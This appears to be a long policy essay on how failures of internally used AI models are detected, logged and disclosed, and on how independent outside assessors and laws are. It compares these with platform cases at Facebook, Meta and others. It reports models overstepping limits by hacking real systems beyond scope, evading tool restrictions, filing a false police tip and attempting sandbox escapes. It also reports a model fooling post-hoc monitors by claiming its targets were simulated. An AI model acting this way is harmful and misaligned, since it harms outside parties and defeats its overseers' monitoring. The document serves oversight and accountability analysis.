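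Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

This is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic's own tests revealed a weakness in the method. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. A search in which Claude reviews Claude's transcripts could fail in the same way. The search did find the incident again, but Anthropic already knew what that incident looked like. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviors reliably.

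Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also reran a research model that had originally stopped by itself. Anthropic had cited that decision in July as grounds for cautious optimism, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

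The September report adds that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A quick first report is still useful because victims need to know at once, but outsiders should treat its account of causes as provisional. Anthropic could correct the account in this case only because it had kept the full transcripts.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody noticed sooner. The company had built up monitoring of its internal coding agents but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

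Sampling works badly for events this rare. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a company reviews a random 1% of its runs, and the reviewer recognizes every bad one, the chance of catching at least one of six is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

Reviewing 10% raises the chance to about 47%. Random samples are good for estimating how often reviewers make mistakes, but a company has to screen every run to find a handful of serious incidents.

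### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described less severe cases that were closer to ordinary work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

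Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report at length. In one case, which occurred during ordinary internal deployment and not an evaluation, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database that normally charges a fee.

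The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to the public but was using internally. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. On July 18, Claude reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

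The police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had followed it up, so the practical harm was slight. But a more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person, and the police would have had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI company.

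Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. Most news reports say Anthropic told the police on October 7, while Anthropic says it told them on October 8, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Their criticism is stronger for the nine or ten days after Anthropic found the tip than for the 72 days before. In July, Anthropic had begun notifying organizations three days after identifying much more complicated incidents, and warning a police department that a tip is false doesn't require a full technical review.

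Still, the company that was criticized had searched its logs and reported what it found. If it had deleted the logs, it would have had nothing to report, and the tip would have remained in a spam folder.

Bot Mutiny, summarizing a report in The Verge, says that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

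Outside testers can also report what they see. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own account of a hacking evaluation of Mythos 5, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to find or disclose what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time.

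### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported for Axios on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating far more incidents than the four serious ones in 481 million transcripts. The sources were again anonymous, and they expected the total to grow.

The two figures are compatible because they count different things. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorized access to somebody else's systems or did something about as bad. Mills's sources counted cases in which a model took steps that "outside evaluators would consider problematic". This includes hijacking a website, but also creating a message board or trying and failing to get past a safeguard. Some of the cases came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. Most were not known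 to have caused harm outside the company.

A total like this also depends on how much testing a company does. Mills cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of certain runs, all on tasks it couldn't solve without escaping. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 incidents and look less safe than a company that ran none. If newspapers or regulators compare developers by the raw total, developers will learn to test less.

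The number is therefore nearly useless as a measure of danger, although it suggests that investigators had much more to examine than the public had heard about. A useful count would separate attempts from successes, tests designed to provoke misbehavior from ordinary work, and effects inside the company from effects outside it. It would also give the total number of runs, so that readers could calculate how often failures occurred.

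### Who notices when there are no users

The delays below run from the event to the point at which the public learned of it.

| Route | Platform case | Delay | Internal-model case | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes what it knows | Facebook's emotion study | Almost 2½ years | Reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview, in its system card | Unclear |
| An affected party notices | Publishers in the six-country feed test | Days | Hugging Face | About 3 to 5 days for the break-in, 8 to 10 for the culprit |
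| An employee leaks | Haugen | Up to about 2 years | Axios's sources | Probably months |
| A court compels documents | Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook | About 5 years | None known | – |
| A later internal search | Facebook's video figures | Up to 2 years | Anthropic's four hacking incidents | About 3 to 8 months |

The delays for internal models look shorter partly because agents capable of causing such failures are recent, so nobody could yet have discovered a five-year-old incident. Some failures from early 2026 may not have become known yet.

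Relying on companies to publish information leaves a gap for models used only internally. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on a model's abilities and behavior, with each model it releases, but an internal-only model has no release to prompt one. Risk reports and separate incident reports can fill this gap, but the company has more discretion over when they cover a particular model.

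Failures on platforms and in the Hugging Face case became known fastest through the affected parties, but these parties are an unreliable source for failures of internal models. The first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed an intruder, and the police had classified theirs as spam. Slovak publishers knew which platform was responsible, but even Hugging Face, which is unusually well equipped to recognize an AI agent, could not initially tell whose agent it was.

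AI companies could make it easier for outsiders to report problems with agents that visit their websites. Each request could include the developer's name and a code for the particular run, so the site's owner would know whom to contact. Some hacking tests need agents that hide their identity, but those agents should be inside a sealed network, where no outsider would see the label anyway. Anthropic has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities and pays for some reports through a bug bounty program. These help people who already know they are dealing with Claude.

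Disclosure by one company also helps uncover failures at others. Hugging Face's announcement led to OpenAI's, which led Anthropic to search its transcripts. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in or kept quiet about it, Anthropic might still not know about the attacks in April. This is a good reason to publish incidents even when everyone affected already knows about them. It applies more to AI companies than to platforms, because AI companies run similar models in similar test environments and are likely to have similar faults.

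### Keeping the logs

Because so few outsiders can notice a failure, a company's own logs become the main evidence, and how long it keeps them limits what it can find. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one company said that it kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. If Anthropic had kept its evaluation transcripts for only 30 days, on July 23 it would have had none from before June 23, and the records of the January and April attacks would have been gone. It would have deleted the record of the false tip in mid-August, six weeks before anyone found the tip.

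The retention period should therefore well exceed the longest delay seen so far. Two years would be a sensible minimum, although that figure is a judgment and doesn't come from any standard. Storage would cost very little compared with what an AI company spends on chips. At an average of one megabyte each, 481 million transcripts would take up 481 terabytes, or about 24 hard drives of 20 terabytes.

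Privacy is a better objection, because transcripts of internal work can contain customers' data, employees' messages and other companies' secrets, and a large archive of them would attract thieves. A company could reduce the risk by keeping a record of each agent's actions and network connections for the full period, while encrypting the transcripts' contents and requiring two people to approve any access. It could also delete customers' personal details sooner. Some incidents would then be harder to reconstruct, but investigators would still know that they had happened.

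Network records deserve particular care because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Mythos 5 could persuade a monitor that PyPI was simulated, but a record of outgoing traffic would have shown a connection to the real PyPI whatever the model wrote. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in some runs. This can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, which reduces what investigators can learn from transcripts alone.

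Logs also have to be complete and hard to alter. Anthropic's first search failed because it did not cover every environment with internet access, so a company needs a list of everywhere its models run, as well as the records from each place. Contracts should require outside testers to keep the same records. No agent should be able to edit or delete its own log, and preferably no team should be able to delete its own.

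Meta's lawsuits show that a company that keeps these records voluntarily is also storing evidence against itself. An AI company could respond by deleting its logs after 30 days and citing privacy, which would be a partly valid reason. A minimum retention period for every developer would remove most of the advantage of deleting logs early. It would also help if regulators and courts were much more lenient with a company that looks for problems and promptly tells the victims about any it finds than with one that waits for somebody else to find them. This leniency shouldn't extend to the damage itself, because companies would then have less reason to prevent it.

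### Protecting the people who report

Logs don't help if the people who read them decide to say nothing, and an employee may then be the only way for the public to find out. Haugen and Axios's sources show how much the value of an employee's account depends on documents. Outsiders could examine Haugen's slides, and Facebook had to answer them in detail. Nobody outside can check the figure of tens of thousands from Axios's sources, find out how many cases were failed attempts, or learn which company had more of them.

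But copying documents is riskier at an AI company. A transcript of a successful attack is partly instructions for repeating it, and it may expose a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed. Companies therefore have good reasons to limit who can read such material, but these limits also mean that fewer employees will see a problem and that the company can more easily work out who reported it.

A reporting channel could avoid some of this by not requiring the employee to take anything. An engineer would give an outside body the date and identifying code of a run, and that body would get the transcript directly from the company's archive. The body would need the right to demand records and the security to hold them, and the method would work only if the archive still contained the run. The channel should also be open to contractors, because all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents happened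 in environments that another company had built.

Aviation protects people who report honest mistakes. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Similarly, an engineer who misconfigured a test environment, or dismissed an alert that turned out to be real, probably knows more about the failure than anyone else and, without some protection, has the most to lose by describing it.

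## The independence of outside assessors

An engineer who reports a failure needs someone outside the company to check the account, and the check is of little use if the company can quietly stop it. Companies usually call the outside assessors they invite independent, but the word can mean several things. An assessor might refuse the company's money but see only the files it chooses to share, or charge a large fee but have a legal right to every file. Independence depends most on who chooses and pays the assessor, who controls access, who can edit or block the findings, and who can end the arrangement.

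### Calo's review boards

An early proposal for platforms left nearly all of these powers with the company. The law professor Ryan Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, suggested that the government or industry commission a version of the Belmont Report for consumer research. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee to apply the report's principles. The committee could fast-track projects clearly meant to help consumers and would look harder at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

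The boards' members would be employees with training in fields such as law and engineering, so the boards would resemble Facebook's later group of five more than a university IRB. Calo thought university-style review was unsuitable for firms that have to move fast and protect trade secrets, and expected many opportunities to game the boards. Still, having to think systematically about its research might help a company make better decisions. After the emotion study, Calo said in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* that Facebook would have fared better with such a board, because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why it approved the study.

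Such a record helps outsiders only if they can read it. Calo did suggest a role for one outsider, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It might offer a safe harbor, meaning some protection from enforcement, to companies whose boards were robust and transparent enough. The commission would then have had a reason to inspect the boards, and companies would have risked losing that protection if their boards became a formality. Facebook set up something like these boards, but no safe harbor followed.

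### Social Science One and the missing half of the data

In April 2018, weeks after the public learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, two academics announced a way to get Facebook's data to researchers. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, called it Social Science One. They were trying to solve an old problem. Companies don't like giving data to people who may publish anything, and nobody trusts research that a company could have suppressed. Their solution was to split the outsider's job in two:

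1. A commission of senior academics signs confidentiality agreements and learns what data the company has. In return, its members give up the right to publish from what they see.
2. The commission chooses topics and datasets, and invites proposals from other academics.
3. Independent reviewers judge the proposals, and charitable foundations pay for the research.
4. The chosen researchers get the data and publish without the company's approval.

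Facebook therefore didn't choose or pay the researchers, and couldn't block their papers. But it still controlled the data. The project's first grants depended on a dataset of web links people had shared on Facebook, and the company spent more than a year trying to release it without exposing anyone's private behavior. In August 2019, the foundations threatened to withdraw if the data didn't arrive by the end of September. In December, the project's leaders complained publicly about the delay.

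Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links and used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. If the noise typically shifts a count by about 40, a link with 40,000 clicks is barely affected, but a researcher can't tell a link with 30 clicks from one with none. The researchers knew about this loss of precision, which was a reasonable tradeoff for privacy.

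Academics had been using a Facebook dataset for a year and a half when Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, noticed in 2021 that it didn't match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Apparently by accident, Facebook had left out about half of its US users, mostly people whose political leanings it couldn't classify. Only Facebook had the original records, so the academics' freedom to publish had not helped anyone find the mistake sooner.

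An assessor who reads an AI company's transcripts could have the same problem. If the company accidentally omits the runs from one outside testing firm, the remaining transcripts may look normal. The assessor needs a second source to compare them with, such as records of how much computing power the company's models used each day.

### The 2020 election studies

Social Science One also led to a more ambitious project. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, King and Persily recommended to Meta two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who formed a team of 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. The academics insisted from the start that they would publish whatever they found. Meta emphasized in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023)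 that it had not paid them and that they didn't answer to it.

The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance, so nobody could choose a more convenient analysis after seeing the results. Unlike the subjects of the emotion study, participants had agreed to take part. The team also let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the process and comment on it publicly.

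Three experiments published in July 2023 changed what people saw for about three months around the election. One replaced Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed, another removed reshared posts, and the third reduced posts from like-minded sources. None measurably reduced political polarization, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about political news.

Wagner concluded in "Independence by Permission" that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes the conclusion that the research was independent, "but it was independence by permission from Meta." One reason is that Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds, according to press coverage collected in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential'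 but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*.

Meta could also influence what the public heard first. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Even if every paper is accurate, the order can favor the company, because early headlines about small effects weaken the case for regulation. Wagner nonetheless found that Meta had mostly kept its promises.

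In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a different problem with the experiment on feed order. It had found that people saw more content from untrustworthy sources when Facebook's ranking algorithm was off, which suggested that the algorithm protected people from misinformation. But during part of the experiment, the algorithm included emergency changes that Facebook had made around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these changes cut the share of misinformation in ordinary feeds by roughly a quarter.

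Suppose, as a made-up example, that 4% of posts in the ranked feed normally come from untrustworthy sources, and the emergency changes reduce this to 3%. If the time-ordered feed has 3.5%, an experiment during the emergency will show that ranking reduces misinformation (3% against 3.5%), but the same experiment in an ordinary month would show that ranking increases it (4% against 3.5%).

The original researchers stood by their results and replied that their paper had already warned that a different algorithm or period might produce different ones. The experiment did measure what it claimed to measure, but Bagchi and colleagues were right that many readers would take the result as a description of Facebook's normal algorithm. The academics could control their analysis but not the product they were analyzing, which Meta could change.

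AI companies could do something similar without meaning to mislead anyone. A company that knows an assessor is coming in February might finish a long-planned upgrade to its monitoring in January and let it lapse in May. To catch this, the assessor would need a log of changes to models and safeguards from well before the visit until well after it.

### What Facebook's FTC-ordered assessor missed

A legal order strengthens an assessor's position, but Facebook's experience with the FTC shows that it isn't enough to ensure independence. Under a 2012 settlement over its privacy practices, Facebook had to get an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, subject to approval by FTC staff. It had to send the FTC the first report, but kept the later ones unless the FTC asked for them.

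Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 found that the controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. But a researcher's app had collected data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook had known about this since December 2015, during the period PwC was assessing.

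PwC's conclusion may have been correct in a narrow sense. Such assessments test whether a company's controls operate as management describes them. Facebook's own rules had long allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends, which meant much of the collection could happen without any control failing. The researcher did break Facebook's rules by passing the data on, but that happened outside Facebook's systems. The public version of the report had so many redactions that outsiders couldn't tell how thoroughly PwC had investigated.

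Facebook's next order, which accompanied a $5 billion penalty, changed the assessor's job. Since 2020, the assessor has had to gather and test evidence instead of relying mainly on what management says. The FTC can remove the assessor, who also reports every quarter to a committee of the company's board. In 2023, the FTC said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. This is only one case, and a new assessor after a scandal would probably have looked harder under any terms. But the law required an assessment both times, so the assessor's new duties are a plausible part of the explanation for these findings.

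### METR's changing terms

No law required AI companies to give access to METR, which conducted several of the assessments described earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that did not provide meaningful oversight. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of the work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it did not have enough access to evaluate the models properly.

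By late 2025, Anthropic was showing METR much more. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. With both versions, the reviewer can tell the public whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted version when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and thought the report mostly presented its evidence clearly.

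The review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, the one that criticized the survey of 16 employees, was less independent because Anthropic could veto its publication. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

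METR removed the companies' veto over publication for its *Frontier Risk Report*, released in May 2026. The report found that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small rogue deployments. METR could use the internal models and read their raw written reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could appear in the public one. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before its release.

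Companies could still redact or anonymize non-public information, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies could also withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their information. The report names four companies, but a fifth could have joined and left without readers knowing.

Silent exit can make published results look better even if every published word is true. Suppose 30% of companies have a serious problem that an assessor would find, and half of these leave before publication, while everyone else stays. The share of published assessments that report a serious problem is then

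(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 0.18

Readers would see a problem at 18% of companies instead of 30%. There is no evidence that anyone left METR's pilot for this reason, but readers cannot rule it out.

METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and it acknowledged that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are reasonable for a report on the whole industry, but they make it harder for a customer, investor or regulator to learn which company is the most careless.

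Money is less of a problem than access to models. METR is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. It uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could probably replace the credit with donations, but no donor can buy access to an internal model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR could carry out without any company's involvement because anyone can download those models.

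### What Anthropic let METR publish

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. They can follow up on a suspicious answer the same day, which is difficult for a reviewer who only gets documents by email.

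Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR passes the financial test fairly easily. Operational independence is harder to claim for evaluators who work in the company's office and on its computers, with access the company can withdraw. They may also come to like the people they are assessing, which is one reason US bank regulators rotate the examiners who lead their work at large banks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so it may eventually get a second opinion on the same question, though it chose those organizations too.

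An assessor with this kind of access can notice when a company's public account is simpler than its internal one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

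The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But "not yet" suggests a comfortable margin, and the private report described no such margin. Without an outsider who had read both versions, nobody could have pointed this out.

METR itself judged in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind these conclusions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

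*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why assessors, as well as companies, should publish their evidence and methods. Other scientists can then check the assessor's reasoning. If an assessor publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and a company can shop for a lenient assessor. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, which Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's own staff, had set out six weeks earlier.

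| Arrangement | Who chose and paid the assessor | Who controlled access | Who could edit or block the findings | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo's review boards | The company | The company | The company, since Calo did not require publication | The company |
| Social Science One | Academics chose, foundations paid | Facebook | Nobody, once researchers had the data | Facebook or the foundations |
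| 2020 election studies | Meta chose the lead academics on advice, but did not pay them | Meta | The academics had the final say | Meta, by withholding data |
| FTC assessments from 2012 | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | Facebook, within the terms of the order | The public saw only a redacted version | Not Facebook, for 20 years |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | METR and the companies agreed to work together, donors paid | Each company | Companies could redact but not veto | Each company, silently |
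| Acceleration assessment | Anthropic invited METR, donors paid | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact, METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic, as no law required it |

In every arrangement, the platform or AI company decided, at least in practice, what the assessor could look at. This was true even when other people chose the assessor, paid for the work or decided the final wording.

### A step toward required access, or a replacement for it

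Supporters of voluntary assessment can point to how fast METR's terms have improved. In three years it went from working under nondisclosure agreements to publishing a report that four of the largest developers couldn't veto. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments and sees the pilot as a step toward a method others could repeat. Lawmakers would find it easier to require something assessors have already learned to do.

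Requiring audits too early is also risky. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor who had to certify something anyway might check whether the company followed its own procedures, as PwC did at Facebook, and the resulting certificate would reassure people but provide very little knowledge.

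Opponents worry that a company will use voluntary access to argue that nothing more is needed. When the election studies came out, Free Press (2023), a campaign group, accused Meta of using a few limited studies to avoid accountability. A company can also withdraw access that it gave voluntarily. In August 2024, less than three months before the next presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used for years to see which public posts were spreading. Fewer people could get access to the replacement it offered.

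The platforms' history leaves unclear how voluntary access affects the chances of a law requiring it. Persily left Social Science One convinced that only a law would get researchers the data they needed, and he drafted one. In that case, the failure of voluntary access strengthened the argument for required access. A bill based on the idea stalled in Congress, while the European Union passed a law giving researchers access to platform data. Voluntary access can evidently come before such a law without doing much to bring it about.

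How a company responds to a bad report is probably the best early sign of whether its outside assessors will stay independent. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. That was embarrassing for Anthropic, but five months later METR had more access than before. If its access had shrunk, other assessors would have learned to soften their criticism. This one good response is limited evidence, though, because METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how a company would treat an assessor who told the public that the company's most valuable model was too dangerous to use.

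It would also help if the public could see when a company withdraws from an assessment. Companies could announce their participation before the assessment begins, and the assessor could publish the date of any withdrawal without giving reasons. A neutral expert, rather than the company, could decide disputes over redactions. A company that intends to accept required access later should find both measures easy to accept now.

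A third sign is what companies ask of legislators. Anthropic and others have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If they later cite that promise as a reason not to pass a law, voluntary access will have replaced legislation. In September, a committee of the British House of Commons invited four companies to appear before it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists what members might ask, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing.

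The same committee then tried to see the material METR had seen. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted assessment because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and pointed to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI safety legislation. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day to ask for a copy in confidence by December 11.

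Byrne's request is a useful test because a report that the committee keeps private won't help a competitor, which removes most of Anthropic's stated objection. Anthropic may reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians can protect a document that rival companies and foreign governments want to read. In that case, it could let the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with it on the safety and security of its models, read the full assessment and tell the committee whether the redactions hide anything Parliament needs to know.

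## Duties set by law

No law required the METR assessment that Byrne's committee asked to read, so Anthropic could largely decide who saw it. Legislators can limit that choice in four different ways. Suppose an AI company plans to connect a new internal model to its training systems next Monday.

- Under a **duty to report**, the company must tell a regulator or the public about the model, usually in its own words and often after Monday.
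- Under a **duty to give access**, it must let certain outsiders look at the model, the logs or the test results if they ask.
- Under a **duty to be audited**, an outsider has to examine the company's work and reach a conclusion, even if nobody suspects a problem.
- Under a **duty to obtain approval**, the model stays disconnected on Monday unless someone with the authority to refuse has agreed.

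Politicians tend to call all four "oversight", but a company can fulfill the first with a report that nobody ever checks.

### The DETOUR bill

The most direct attempt to regulate platform experiments in the United States was the DETOUR Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, first introduced in 2019. The last version, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), would have applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users a month. It covered behavioral experiments "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users", and a company running one would have had to:

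1. get each participant's express consent, which a clause in the general terms of service could not supply
2. tell participants the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days, and tell the public about any such research meant to increase engagement or sales
3. set up an independent review board with the power to approve, change or reject the research
4. register the board with the FTC, including its members' names, pay and conflicts of interest

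If the company discovered that it lacked someone's consent, it had two business days to get it. If it failed, it had to delete the person's data or, if that wasn't possible, stop the research.

The bill would have required both consent and approval for Facebook's emotion study. The 2017 test that moved publishers out of the main feed would probably have needed neither, since Facebook didn't design it to affect anyone's emotions. The bill would not have covered OkCupid, which was too small. Like the Common Rule's trigger, the bill relied on what the experimenter intended, which outsiders can't check.

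The bill's review board would have had little independence from the company, which would have chosen its members. A summary from Senator Thune's office (2021) called an earlier version of the board an "internal Independent Review Board". But the FTC would have learned who sat on the board, what they earned and how they could veto a study, which is more than Facebook ever published about its group of five.

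DETOUR never got a vote in either chamber, despite support from both parties. Its cosponsors in 2023 included John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican. LegiScan's *DETOUR Act* (2021), a bill-tracking page, lists that year's Senate version as dead after referral to committee, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists the last version as defunct. Committees don't have to explain why they ignore a bill, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

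One likely reason is that the early wording was very broad. The 2019 version of U.S. Congress' *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* defined the research it covered as the study of people's behavior, "including through human experimentation", which describes nearly any A/B test. If a platform runs 100,000 tests a year on 1% of its users each, the average user is in 1,000 of them and would get almost three consent requests a day. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* praised the bill's goals but objected that its ambiguity would let the commission second-guess every design decision. The forum argued that, on the broadest reading, almost all large websites would be presumptively illegal. The sponsors later narrowed the definition to emotional manipulation, which fixed much of the problem but left out most of the experiments that worry people. By then,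 Congress had also spent years failing to agree on a general privacy law, and a bill about experiments was unlikely to pass before one.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers much more. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services might contribute to harms such as illegal content, damage to elections or risks to children. They must also do so before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The Act doesn't define a critical impact, but a test that removes news from a whole country's feeds could well qualify.

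The other three duties require the platform to give information to outsiders. Each year, the platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and give that auditor the necessary data and access to its premises. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study these risks. And when the European Commission or the national regulator asks, the platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. This last duty should allow a regulator to ask what an A/B test found. In the United States, such findings have mostly come out through leaks or lawsuits.

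The Act doesn't make platforms wait for permission, but its duty to assess risks first can work almost as quickly. On April 22, 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok because it had not assessed the risks, including addiction, before launching TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded people for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission could begin by asking for the risk assessment TikTok should already have had, without having to prove that the rewards were addictive.

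Cases about the quality of a company's work have gone more slowly. The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made such access too burdensome. Vetted researchers could not apply for non-public data until that month, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began, because the detailed rules weren't ready. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and that the company's risk assessment had not adequately addressed this. TikTok had already gone through more than one yearly audit, but these had not resolved the issue.

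Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which is enough to get executives' attention. But the fine on X was far smaller than most people would expect from that figure.

### A French court stops a Google test

Publishers can sometimes stop an experiment even when no law specifically covers experiments. In November 2024, Google announced that it would hide results from EU news publishers from 1% of users in nine European countries, to measure what news was worth to its search engine. An association of French magazine publishers argued in the Paris commercial court that the test would break commitments Google had made to France's competition authority about paying for news. The court ordered Google not to run the test in France, with a penalty of €900,000 for each day it disobeyed.

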